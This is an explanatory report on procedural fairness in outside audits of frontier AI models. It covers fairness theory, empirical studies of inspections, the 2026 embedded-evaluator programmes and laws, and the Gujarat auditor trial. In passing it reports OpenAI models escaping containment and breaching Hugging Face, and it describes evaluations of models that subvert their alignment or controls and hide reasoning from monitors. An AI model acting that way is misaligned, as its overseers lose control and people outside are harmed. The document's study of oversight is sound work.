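# Procedural Fairness in Third-Party Audits and Evaluations of Frontier AI Models

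## What makes an audit procedure fair?

In a third-party audit of a frontier AI model, an organisation outside the developer checks the developer's claims and practices against stated criteria. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Procedural fairness is the fairness of the process used to reach a decision or finding, as distinct from whether the result is good. The idea developed around courts, and researchers have since applied it to workplaces, government inspectors and laboratories. It matters in AI audits because a finding can delay a release or wrongly reassure the public, and hardly anyone outside the audit can check it.

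*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, evaluation and auditing, terms that are often used interchangeably. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation operating it. An audit is a systematic process in which a qualified party examines a company's activities, records, technology and claims to assure others that the company's information is accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. A team that measures how often a model gives dangerous advice has evaluated it. If the team then compares its figure with the one the developer published, it has verified a claim. An audit would use both, and might also examine who inside the company can overrule a bad result.

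### One audit from start to finish

A hypothetical case shows the stages of an audit. A developer is about to release a model and claims that its safeguards let through fewer than 1 in 100 requests for help with attacking a power grid. It appoints an outside firm to check this claim. They agree on a scope that covers the safeguards but not the company's defences against theft of the model. The firm's staff get three weeks of access to a nearly final version, and they can read its answers but cannot inspect its internals. They write 300 requests and record the model's responses.

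Two graders then score the answers and count six that gave real help, or 2 per cent, which is above the claimed rate. The developer sees a draft and replies that four of the six contain nothing beyond an undergraduate textbook. Without those four, the rate falls to 0.7 per cent and the claim holds. The firm has to rule on the objection before it publishes a report, probably with passages removed that could help an attacker. Months later, a rival company or a researcher who gets different results may want to challenge the finding, but can do so only if there is a body to hear the challenge.

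Someone could tilt the result at any of these stages, mostly without lying, for example by choosing a lenient firm, a narrow scope or a short testing period. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

### A right answer and no guarantee of reaching it

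In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls sorted procedures by whether there is an independent standard for the right result, and whether the procedure is sure to meet it. In perfect procedural justice, there is such a standard and the procedure always meets it. If people agree that equal slices of cake are fair, they can give the last slice to the person who cuts the cake, who will then cut equal slices out of self-interest. In pure procedural justice, there is no independent standard. When people gamble on fair terms, any division of the winnings that results is fair because the bets were fair. In imperfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard, but the procedure may fail to meet it. Rawls's example is a criminal trial, where the correct verdict depends on whether the defendant committed the crime, but a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent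 person.

An audit is the same kind of procedure as a trial. Once "help" has been defined, the safeguards in the invented case have a true failure rate, which the firm is trying to estimate from a sample. If the requests were a random sample, six failures in 300 would give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 4.3 per cent, and two failures would give about 0.1 to 2.4 per cent. The claimed limit of 1 per cent lies inside both ranges. The dispute over the four textbook answers therefore decides whether the measured rate is above or below the limit, but not whether the claim is true. Testing more requests would narrow the ranges, but the results would still apply only to requests like those on the list, and attackers will think of others.

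Better access helps, but it does not guarantee a reliable result. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade confidence in an audit's conclusions, and they say the top two are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out material deception by the company. Even then, an audit of an honest company would produce an unreliable number if the list of test requests were unrepresentative.

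Some parts of an audit are closer to Rawls's pure case. Whether a textbook answer counts as help depends on how someone defines help, and someone also has to decide whether 1 in 100 is a tolerable rate. Where such choices have no independently right answer, their fairness depends on who made them and when. A firm that writes the definition down before testing has much less to argue about afterwards.

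In the imperfect case, a true finding does not prove that the procedure was fair, since a biased auditor can be right by luck. Even a fair procedure will sometimes produce a false finding, so it needs a way to catch mistakes.

### Leventhal's six rules as conditions for an audit

The standard list of what makes a procedure fair comes from the social psychologist Gerald Leventhal, who proposed six rules by which he thought people judge procedures in *What Should Be Done with Equity Theory?* (1980). According to Bobocel and Gosse's historical review, *Procedural Justice*, most of his ideas were speculative when he published them, but later studies of resource allocation and workplace decisions supported the rules. Leventhal expected people to give some rules more weight than others, and he expected the weights to vary with the setting.

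The table gives each rule as Bobocel and Gosse report it, with a condition that somebody could check in a model audit. The conditions are adaptations, since Leventhal had nothing like software testing in mind.

| Rule | Leventhal's meaning | Condition for a model audit |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Decision-makers apply the procedure alike across people and over time | Developers whose models raise the same question face the same tests, access, effort and pass mark, and the auditor records a reason for every departure |
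| Bias suppression | The procedure keeps out self-interest and blind attachment to preconceptions | Nobody who gains from a particular finding chooses the auditor, sets its pay or scores the answers, and the auditor publishes its financial ties |
| Accuracy | Decisions rest on as much good information and informed opinion as possible | The report gives the access, methods and margin of error behind each finding, in enough detail for a second competent team to repeat the work |
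| Correctability | People have opportunities to modify or reverse wrong decisions | Someone other than the original auditor can reopen a finding within a stated time, and the correction appears wherever the finding did |
| Representativeness | The procedure reflects the concerns of all the groups it may affect | Affected groups can comment when the auditor sets the scope and before it settles its conclusions, and the report answers them |
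| Ethicality | The procedure is compatible with prevailing moral and ethical values | The auditor keeps to the law and to its undertakings, and its tests do no harm to outsiders |

An auditor can't always satisfy all six rules at once. The psychologist Tom Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), gives an example from research on sentencing. Magistrates need wide latitude to fit a sentence to the individual offender, but that latitude leads to very different sentences for the same crime. The power-grid audit has the same problem. Sending the same 300 requests to every developer's model is consistent, but a model with an unusual safeguard may need different requests to expose its weak points, in which case the consistent test is less accurate. The rules can also support one another. A fixed scoring guide makes grading more consistent and leaves a grader less room to favour anyone.

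### A hearing without a veto

English common law included part of this list long before psychologists arrived at it. Its two rules of natural justice are to hear the other side and to let nobody be a judge in their own cause. Courts have applied the second rule strictly. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside a Lord Chancellor's decree in favour of a canal company because he owned shares in it, although the judges did not think the shares had influenced him. By that standard, an auditor with a financial stake in the finding should not conduct the audit, even if its staff are honest. Under the first rule, the developer in the invented case should see the six answers that the graders counted as real help, not just the total, and have time to respond before publication. An auditor could follow both rules and still get the failure rate wrong, so accuracy has to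 be a separate condition.

In the 1970s, the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker studied how much say the parties to a dispute should have. They distinguished process control (control over the presentation of evidence) from decision control (control over the verdict). Bobocel and Gosse recount that people in these simulated disputes preferred procedures that let them present their own evidence, and thought them fairer, even when a third party had full control over the verdict. Later researchers named this effect "voice" and have repeatedly replicated it.

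In an audit, the line between process control and decision control is fairly clear. A developer exercises process control when it supplies its own test logs or disputes the textbook answers. If it can rewrite the conclusion or block the report, it has decision control and is again assessing its own work. Brundage and colleagues draw the same line, arguing that companies should have structured opportunities to correct factual errors but no undue influence on conclusions.

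Process control is harder to separate from decision control at the start of an audit than at the end, and it comes close to being decision control when one side holds nearly all the evidence. A litigant doesn't usually decide what the judge may look at, but the developer in the invented case chose the model version, the length of the test and the depth of access. With enough choices like these, it could determine the result before the firm wrote its first request.

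*A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* explains that Thibaut and Walker also separated "cognitive conflicts", which are mainly about the truth, from "conflicts of interest". Their 1978 theory favoured giving a disinterested third party control of both the evidence and the decision in conflicts about truth, but leaving the evidence to the disputants in conflicts of interest. The failure rate of a safeguard is a question of truth, so on their reasoning the auditor should direct the investigation. The developer's hearing then has the narrower purpose of catching the auditor's mistakes and showing the developer that somebody listened.

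### Whose fairness

The developer has an obvious claim to fair treatment, because a false alarm can hurt its sales and reputation. Its rivals also have a claim, even though they take no part in the audit. If the evaluator lets one company patch a safeguard and try again but reports another company's first result, the second company has a grievance even if both results are correct. The public has a claim because a false all-clear can expose people to harm. Brundage and colleagues point out that people outside the companies live with the outcomes of these systems and have little ability to scrutinise or contest them. The evaluator also has claims, chiefly to the access it was promised and to payment that doesn't depend on a favourable result.

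These claims can conflict. A long reply period helps the developer and usually improves accuracy, but if the model is already on sale, the public bears the risk while the auditor and developer argue. Publishing all six harmful answers would let other researchers check the scoring, but it would also make those answers available to anyone planning an attack. A retest after repairs may lead to a safer model for the public, but the rival may then have a justified complaint. Because a procedure can be fair to the developer and unfair to somebody else, an auditor who calls a procedure fair should specify who it is fair to.

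### Does procedure matter to the people on the receiving end?

Tyler's 1988 paper is the best-known attempt to find out which of Leventhal's rules people actually use. In the spring of 1984, interviewers telephoned a random sample of Chicago residents and completed 1,575 interviews. Of these people, 733 had dealt with the police or the courts in the previous year, and Tyler analysed the 652 whose contact was substantial enough. Nearly half had called the police for help, 31 per cent had been stopped by the police, and 23 per cent had gone to court. He asked them about each feature of the procedure, the result, and how fair and satisfactory the whole experience had been.

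Fairness mattered much more than winning. Judgments of fairness explained, on average, 24 per cent of the variation in satisfaction and in views of the authorities that the favourability of outcomes and treatment left unexplained. Favourability added about 1 per cent once fairness was accounted for. The procedural criteria together explained 69 per cent of the variation in how fair people thought the process was. The strongest criterion was how hard the authorities had tried to be fair, with a standardised weight of 0.30, followed by honesty (0.23), ethicality (0.21), representation and the quality of the decision (0.17 each), and correctability (0.14). Direct reports of bias had a weight of only 0.07.

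Consistency, which earlier studies had ranked first, had a weight of 0.04 and was not statistically significant. This is weaker evidence against the consistency condition than it appears. Tyler suggests that most of his respondents were not in a dispute with anyone, and consistency did matter more to people who had received a bad outcome. A developer that has competitors and receives a poor audit result is more like those people than like someone who called the police about a burglary.

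Tyler's other findings warrant caution. The data are correlational, as Tyler acknowledges, so they can't show that fair treatment caused the favourable opinions. His strongest predictor, how hard the officials tried to be fair, is nearly the same question as the outcome it predicts. He also found process control and decision control so closely correlated (0.56) that he merged them, so the survey doesn't show whether a hearing satisfies people who have no control over the decision. The evidence that it does comes from Thibaut and Walker's experiments and those that followed.

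*Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) comes closer to an audit, because it covers inspectors rating organisations. It followed 410 Australian nursing homes after the federal government took over their inspection. Teams of at least two people, one of them a trained nurse, spent an average of 6.5 hours in each home and rated it on 31 standards. They then met the staff to discuss the ratings, sometimes going back for more evidence, and the home had six weeks to object to the final report. Inspectors returned to 341 homes, mostly 18 to 20 months later. Where the same director was still in charge, the researchers sent a questionnaire about the fairness of the process, and 83 per cent replied.

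Directors who thought the process was fair were more satisfied with it. Satisfaction had a correlation of 0.54 with overall procedural justice, compared with 0.01 with the home's first set of ratings and 0.15 with its second. Among the 192 homes in the main analysis, perceived fairness did not significantly predict better compliance at the second inspection, after controlling for compliance at the first. Each additional point on a ten-point fairness scale was associated with an estimated improvement of 0.15 of a standard, with a standard error of 0.20, which is consistent with a modest effect or none. Fear of penalties did not significantly predict improvement either. Praise from inspectors did, as did one component of fairness when analyzed separately, the director's sense of having had some control over the process.

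Directors who argued more may simply have talked their ratings up, an explanation Makkai and Braithwaite call obvious and strong. They counter that independent inspectors rating the same homes agreed very closely, with reliabilities of 0.93 to 0.96, but they also call for better designs, ideally experiments, to rule out such rival explanations. They warn that most directors were content with the scheme to begin with, so other rules might matter more in an industry where disputes are more common. The study is a poor basis for arguing that a fair audit will make a developer behave more safely, but it gives some support to the narrower view that managers respond when inspectors listen to them.

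The study also found that, despite those high reliabilities, 35 per cent of directors disagreed that inspection teams were "pretty consistent" in how they worked. Perceived accuracy, measured by asking directors whether they accepted their ratings, had almost no relation to satisfaction (0.08). People being inspected can misjudge whether a procedure is sound, and can be satisfied with it for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. A survey of satisfied developers would therefore be weak evidence that audits are fair, so the conditions in the table concern what auditors do.

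### Crime laboratories as a precedent

*Using Procedural Justice to Understand, Explain, and Prevent Decision-Making Errors* (Behson and Koppl, 2013) applied all six of Leventhal's rules to forensic science in criminal cases and found deficiencies under every one. Crime laboratories, like model auditors, produce specialist findings that carry great weight with people who can't check them.

In one experiment on consistency, 12 per cent of fingerprint examiners reversed their own earlier decisions when they saw the same evidence again. In another, 17 DNA analysts received evidence from a case without its background information. Twelve excluded the suspect, four called the evidence inconclusive and one implicated him. An audit could test consistency similarly by giving two teams the same answers from a model and checking whether their scores agree.

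Forensic examiners were biased partly by money and rank, since most American crime laboratories answered to police departments, and partly by what they knew about a case. One set of laboratory notes recorded that a detective wanted to connect a particular man to the scene. Behson and Koppl recommend sequential unmasking, in which examiners see potentially biasing information only after making the judgments it could distort. At the time, they knew of no public crime laboratory that had adopted it. Graders in a model audit could likewise score answers without knowing whose model produced them or what failure rate its developer had claimed.

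Errors in forensic science were difficult to correct because a single laboratory usually both examined and interpreted the evidence, and some tests used up the sample. Fingerprint examiners asked a colleague to verify a match, but the colleague generally knew that the first examiner had found one. If the colleague declined to confirm it, the guidelines did not forbid asking another, a practice Behson and Koppl call "verification shopping". Brundage and colleagues worry that AI companies could similarly shop for a favourable auditor, and propose standard terms of engagement to prevent it. In forensic science, the main remedies are blind verification and sending a random share of the evidence to several laboratories, with an inquiry whenever their results differ.

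The precedent is stronger evidence of faults than of remedies that work. Behson and Koppl reviewed other people's research and did not test whether laboratories that followed the six rules made fewer errors. Their estimate of 20,000 false felony convictions a year in the United States is doubtful because it applies an error rate from capital rape-murder cases in the 1980s to all felonies.

The ethicality rule also has different requirements in criminal cases and model audits. Under the presumption of innocence, an examiner in a criminal case resolves unclear evidence in favor of the accused. Model auditing has no settled equivalent. If the firm in the hypothetical case can't decide whether four textbook answers count as help, siding with the developer may leave the public relying on a safeguard that doesn't work, while siding against it may punish a company that told the truth. The firm could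 at least announce which of these errors it would rather risk before anyone sees an answer.

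## Who audits frontier models today, and under what rules?

In the power-grid example, the developer decided that there would be an audit and chose the firm. Most outside testing of frontier models still begins that way, with a contract signed before a release. Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to let evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months. Government institutes run their own tests, and the European Union, Illinois and California have passed laws on inspecting or auditing developers. Anyone can run a public benchmark on a released model. These five regimes differ in who starts the work, who chooses the auditor, what the audit covers and what follows from a bad finding, though in most of them the developer decides how to respond.

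### Testing under contract before release

According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, its members use outside assessors in three ways, and the developer decides when to engage one and in how much depth. In confirmation, the assessor checks tests the developer has already run, for example by repeating those whose results fell close to a danger threshold. In a robustness assessment, the assessor applies methods it chooses itself. In supplementation, the assessor provides expertise or staff the developer lacks. The Forum acknowledges that supplementation is less about evaluating safety claims. A developer can truthfully list all three as "third-party assessment", although an outsider doing supplementation is hardly an auditor.

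OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. For GPT-5, it arranged assessments in areas including long-horizon autonomy, deception, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named three private testers it had worked with: METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit), Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. OpenAI said it reports on their findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models.

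The terms of an evaluation contract are only as firm as the weaker party's ability to enforce them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days to evaluate a model called Astra before its release. SecureBio got four, and noted the shortfall in a public disclosure. After a bad finding, according to NPR, a developer might disclose the behaviour, fix it and test again, or postpone the release. The developer decides which, and the evaluator's main leverage is whatever the contract lets it publish.

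Contract testing can take place independently of model releases. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then published a joint report after the companies approved which non-public details it could disclose. METR designed the exercise to assess companies rather than single models, and to be repeated periodically. This catches risks from internally used models that a pre-release test would miss, but participation was still voluntary.

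### The pledges of September 2026

Embedded evaluation became an industry commitment after OpenAI's models escaped containment in July 2026, reached the open internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI developers. OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a third outside researcher to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site over three visits.

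On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow development and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a matching pledge the same day. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes him as promising "employee-like access" to internal systems.

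Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values. CNBC (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying for this work directly, and that the company admitted there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term.

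Outsiders soon proposed standards. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions:

- The evaluators are independent of the company and have full editorial control.
- Several organisations take part, with different expertise, and can make their disagreements known.
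- Evaluators can be open about their methods, findings and terms of access.
- The company can't retaliate against an evaluator for an unflattering conclusion.
- Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' and other third parties' data.

The signatories wanted such conditions codified and enforced, but for now a company can ignore any of them without legal consequences. OpenAI set out its own preferences four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company named four areas for testing and seven principles for assessors, including time to fix findings before publication.

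### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures the company fixes any problems.

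The Accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and acknowledged that turning the four steps into law might later make sense.

Auditors check whether monitoring is "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer designs its monitoring to flag only hacking attempts. An auditor who finds that it reliably flags them has met the Accord's requirement, even if the system ignores requests for help with nerve agents. The Accord lists chemical threats among the areas to monitor, but it sets no standard for how well a company must monitor them. Companies therefore have a duty of honour to be audited, but auditors don't have the criteria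 they would need.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Negotiations over the details were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a Reuters report from earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. One person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

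On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. METR can examine the company's conduct as well as its models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices.

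Clubic, a French technology site, describes three tiers that Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators. At the first, an evaluator runs a narrowly defined investigation with whatever access Anthropic grants, and needs the company's approval to publish. At the second, the evaluator has more access and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The third adds near-employee access, and so far only METR has it. SecureBio is at the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also mentions early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

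Anthropic decides whether evaluators move up a tier. It describes the lower tiers as a trial period in which evaluators show that they can keep secrets and have the skills and resources for the work. Those are sensible things to check, but Anthropic will also be reading the evaluators' reports while it decides whether to promote them.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Their assignments at OpenAI are much narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

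According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. OpenAI has given Apollo four claims to assess: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. This is close to an audit in the strict sense, because each claim can turn out false. Apollo had proposed this kind of design in September in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

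METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi quotes a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that this scope is "less expansive" than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on what it will cover.

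Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It will have six weeks of access, from early December 2026 into January 2027, with a longer follow-up intended in early 2027. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves individual Transluce staff members and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

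Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. It will help monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Under the Frontier Model Forum's classification, this is mostly supplementation. Zvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and counting it as a fourth audit would be generous.

Whether all this fulfils Altman's pledge is in dispute. Transluce, one of the four assessors, states that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI replies that the field has no standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Zvi, writing in late November, notes that none of the four assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, a gap in scope that more access alone would not close.

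Staff who deal with evaluators have reason to be cautious. OpenAI fired three employees that autumn for, in its words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. CNBC reports that one, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were afraid to speak. An embedded evaluator depends on candid conversations, so this fear would weaken the regime even if OpenAI was right about the dismissals.

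Evaluators in both programmes report bad findings to the company first. Transluce will also give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can raise disagreements there, so the evidence reaches people other than the managers whose work is under review. But neither company has published a term requiring it to delay a release or stop a training run because an evaluator objects.

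Courts can still rule on the underlying conduct. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's announcement, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for dangerous capabilities, often before release. In its 2025 survey answers, OpenAI lists both among its outside testers, under their earlier names, the UK and US AI Safety Institutes. Both are public bodies, but neither has the statutory power to demand access to an unreleased model, so they rely on agreements with developers.

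Testing by a government institute differs from contract testing mainly in who chooses the tester. A developer can decline to share a model, but if it agrees, the institute assigns its own staff and taxpayers fund them. An institute may also have access to classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as an area where outside assessment is particularly helpful because developers may lack the expertise.

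After a bad finding, a government institute can warn the developer and brief ministers or officials, but it has no authority to block the release. A developer that dislikes the results can be less forthcoming with its next model, so the institute has some of the same reasons to be tactful as a private evaluator.

### What the law requires

The European Commission has the strongest power to inspect frontier models. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the documents it has obtained from the developer are not enough to judge compliance. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks (large-scale harms from the most capable models), particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Commission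 can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

Under Article 93, the Commission can also act on what it finds by asking a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, a developer that refuses access or ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. However, Article 92 allows inspections when there is cause and does not require regular ones.

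For routine outside evaluation, European law relies on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. The developer picks the evaluator. Developers are exempt if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early and could not find anyone qualified. Because signing is voluntary, NPR is right that the Act recommends outside evaluation but does not require it. Companies that sign the Code, however, promise more than the Act requires.

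Illinois has gone furthest in the United States. Its SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, so developers will no longer decide whether to have one. NPR's statement in autumn 2026 that no law mandates third-party evaluation is true only of duties already in force. Developers now release new models every few months, so an annual audit that examines only the current model will miss several others. The audit therefore has to focus mainly on the company's lasting practices.

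California has focused on who the auditors are. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The policy nonprofit Fathom introduced the idea of these organisations in 2025, proposing that the government license private groups to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licence or registry can keep out unqualified auditors, but neither by itself requires a developer to hire an auditor.

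New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies on large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The final version of the Act does not require independent audits.

A federal law could replace this patchwork. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Its key provisions include independent verification organisations. The bill had not become law when CNBC described it in October. OpenAI told one of the sponsors that it supported the verification provision, and says it prefers a federal requirement for independent technical assessments. President Trump has praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he intends to let companies police themselves.

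### Public benchmarks

A public benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method that anyone with access to a model can run. It is an evaluation rather than an audit, but its results affect reputations. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks of industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August.

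Developers have the least say over who tests their released models in independent benchmarking. Testers don't have to ask the developer, which has no general right to see a score before publication or to reply. The most it can lose from a low score is customers or prestige. This testing partly overlaps with contract testing, because developers run benchmarks themselves and sometimes give the benchmarks' owners early access. For example, OpenAI included METR's time-horizon benchmark, which measures the length of task a model can complete, in the outside evaluations of GPT-5.

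The table shows how each regime settles the four questions. "Contract" includes a developer's agreement with a government institute. The statutory row covers only Article 92 of the EU AI Act and the related enforcement articles, because the audits required in Illinois have not yet begun.

| Regime | Who starts the audit? | Who chooses the auditor? | What does it cover? | What follows from a bad finding? |
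|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing under contract | Contract: the developer invites an evaluator | Contract: the developer | Contract: usually one model and a few risks | Not settled: the developer decides |
| Embedded evaluation | Contract, following voluntary pledges | Contract: the developer, which at OpenAI may also approve individual staff | Contract: company practices at Anthropic, narrower assignments at OpenAI | Mostly not settled: a contract may send the report to a board committee |
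| Government institutes | Contract: the developer agrees to share an unreleased model | The institute assigns its own staff | Contract: mainly dangerous capabilities | Not settled: the institute can warn but not block |
| Statutory inspection | Binding rule: the Commission, on stated grounds | Binding rule: the Commission, which may appoint experts | Binding rule: compliance and systemic risk | Binding rule: requests to restrict or withdraw the model, backed by fines |
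| Public benchmarks | Not settled: anyone with access | Not settled: evaluators appoint themselves | Not settled: the benchmark's author decides | Not settled: the market reacts or doesn't |

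## Can an auditor be unbiased when the developer chooses or pays it?

Developers choose most of the outside evaluators who test their models, and they pay some of them. Leventhal's rule against bias would prohibit both practices. Critics focus mostly on payment, but an unpaid evaluator can still depend on the developer for access, and one that depends on nobody may have made up its mind beforehand. The best evidence on what reduces bias comes from factory audits in India, where the same audit firms began to report differently after researchers changed who chose and paid them.

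### Where bias comes from

A developer's choice of auditor can bias a result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose two firms could do the power-grid job, and only one of them counts textbook answers as real help. A developer that knows this can hire the other firm and get a lower failure rate. Payment also gives the firm a reason to adjust scores in the developer's favor or do less thorough work, since a cheap audit that finds nothing suits both sides.

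The hope of being invited back affects even evaluators who charge nothing. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) draws on earlier work about researchers who rely on technology companies' infrastructure and feel an unspoken pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. A developer can also sue an evaluator or shut it out after an unwelcome report. Even if this happens rarely, other evaluators will notice and may become more cautious.

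An auditor's other business with the developer can be worth far more than the audit. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. They also note that some evaluators hire former employees of AI companies, who may own shares they can't yet sell, and that individual assessors may hope for a job at the company they are assessing.

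Evaluators' own views about AI risk can bias them for or against the developer. Someone who took up the work because they fear a catastrophe may read an ambiguous transcript as scheming, while someone who finds that fear silly may read it as a glitch. Scoring rules fixed in advance and blind grading do more to reduce this bias than funding rules, which won't change either person's views.

### The Gujarat experiment

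*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required factories with high pollution potential to hire an outside firm every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The scheme already had safeguards. Audit teams needed qualified members and had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off audit firms that filed false reports.

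These safeguards hadn't worked. Plants that chose their own auditors paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that many auditors weren't taking all the readings.

The trial covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. About half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

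- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the work and left a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges that didn't compete for these audits repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

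Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the plants under the old system, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen. Those auditors had reported 7 per cent of plants as over the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 per cent were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

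The new system cut these false reports by about 80 per cent, or 23 percentage points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of 34 in the second year), so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm's reports under the two systems. Readings under the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance, so better firms joining the scheme can't explain the fall in false reports. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39 per cent of particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the back-checks.

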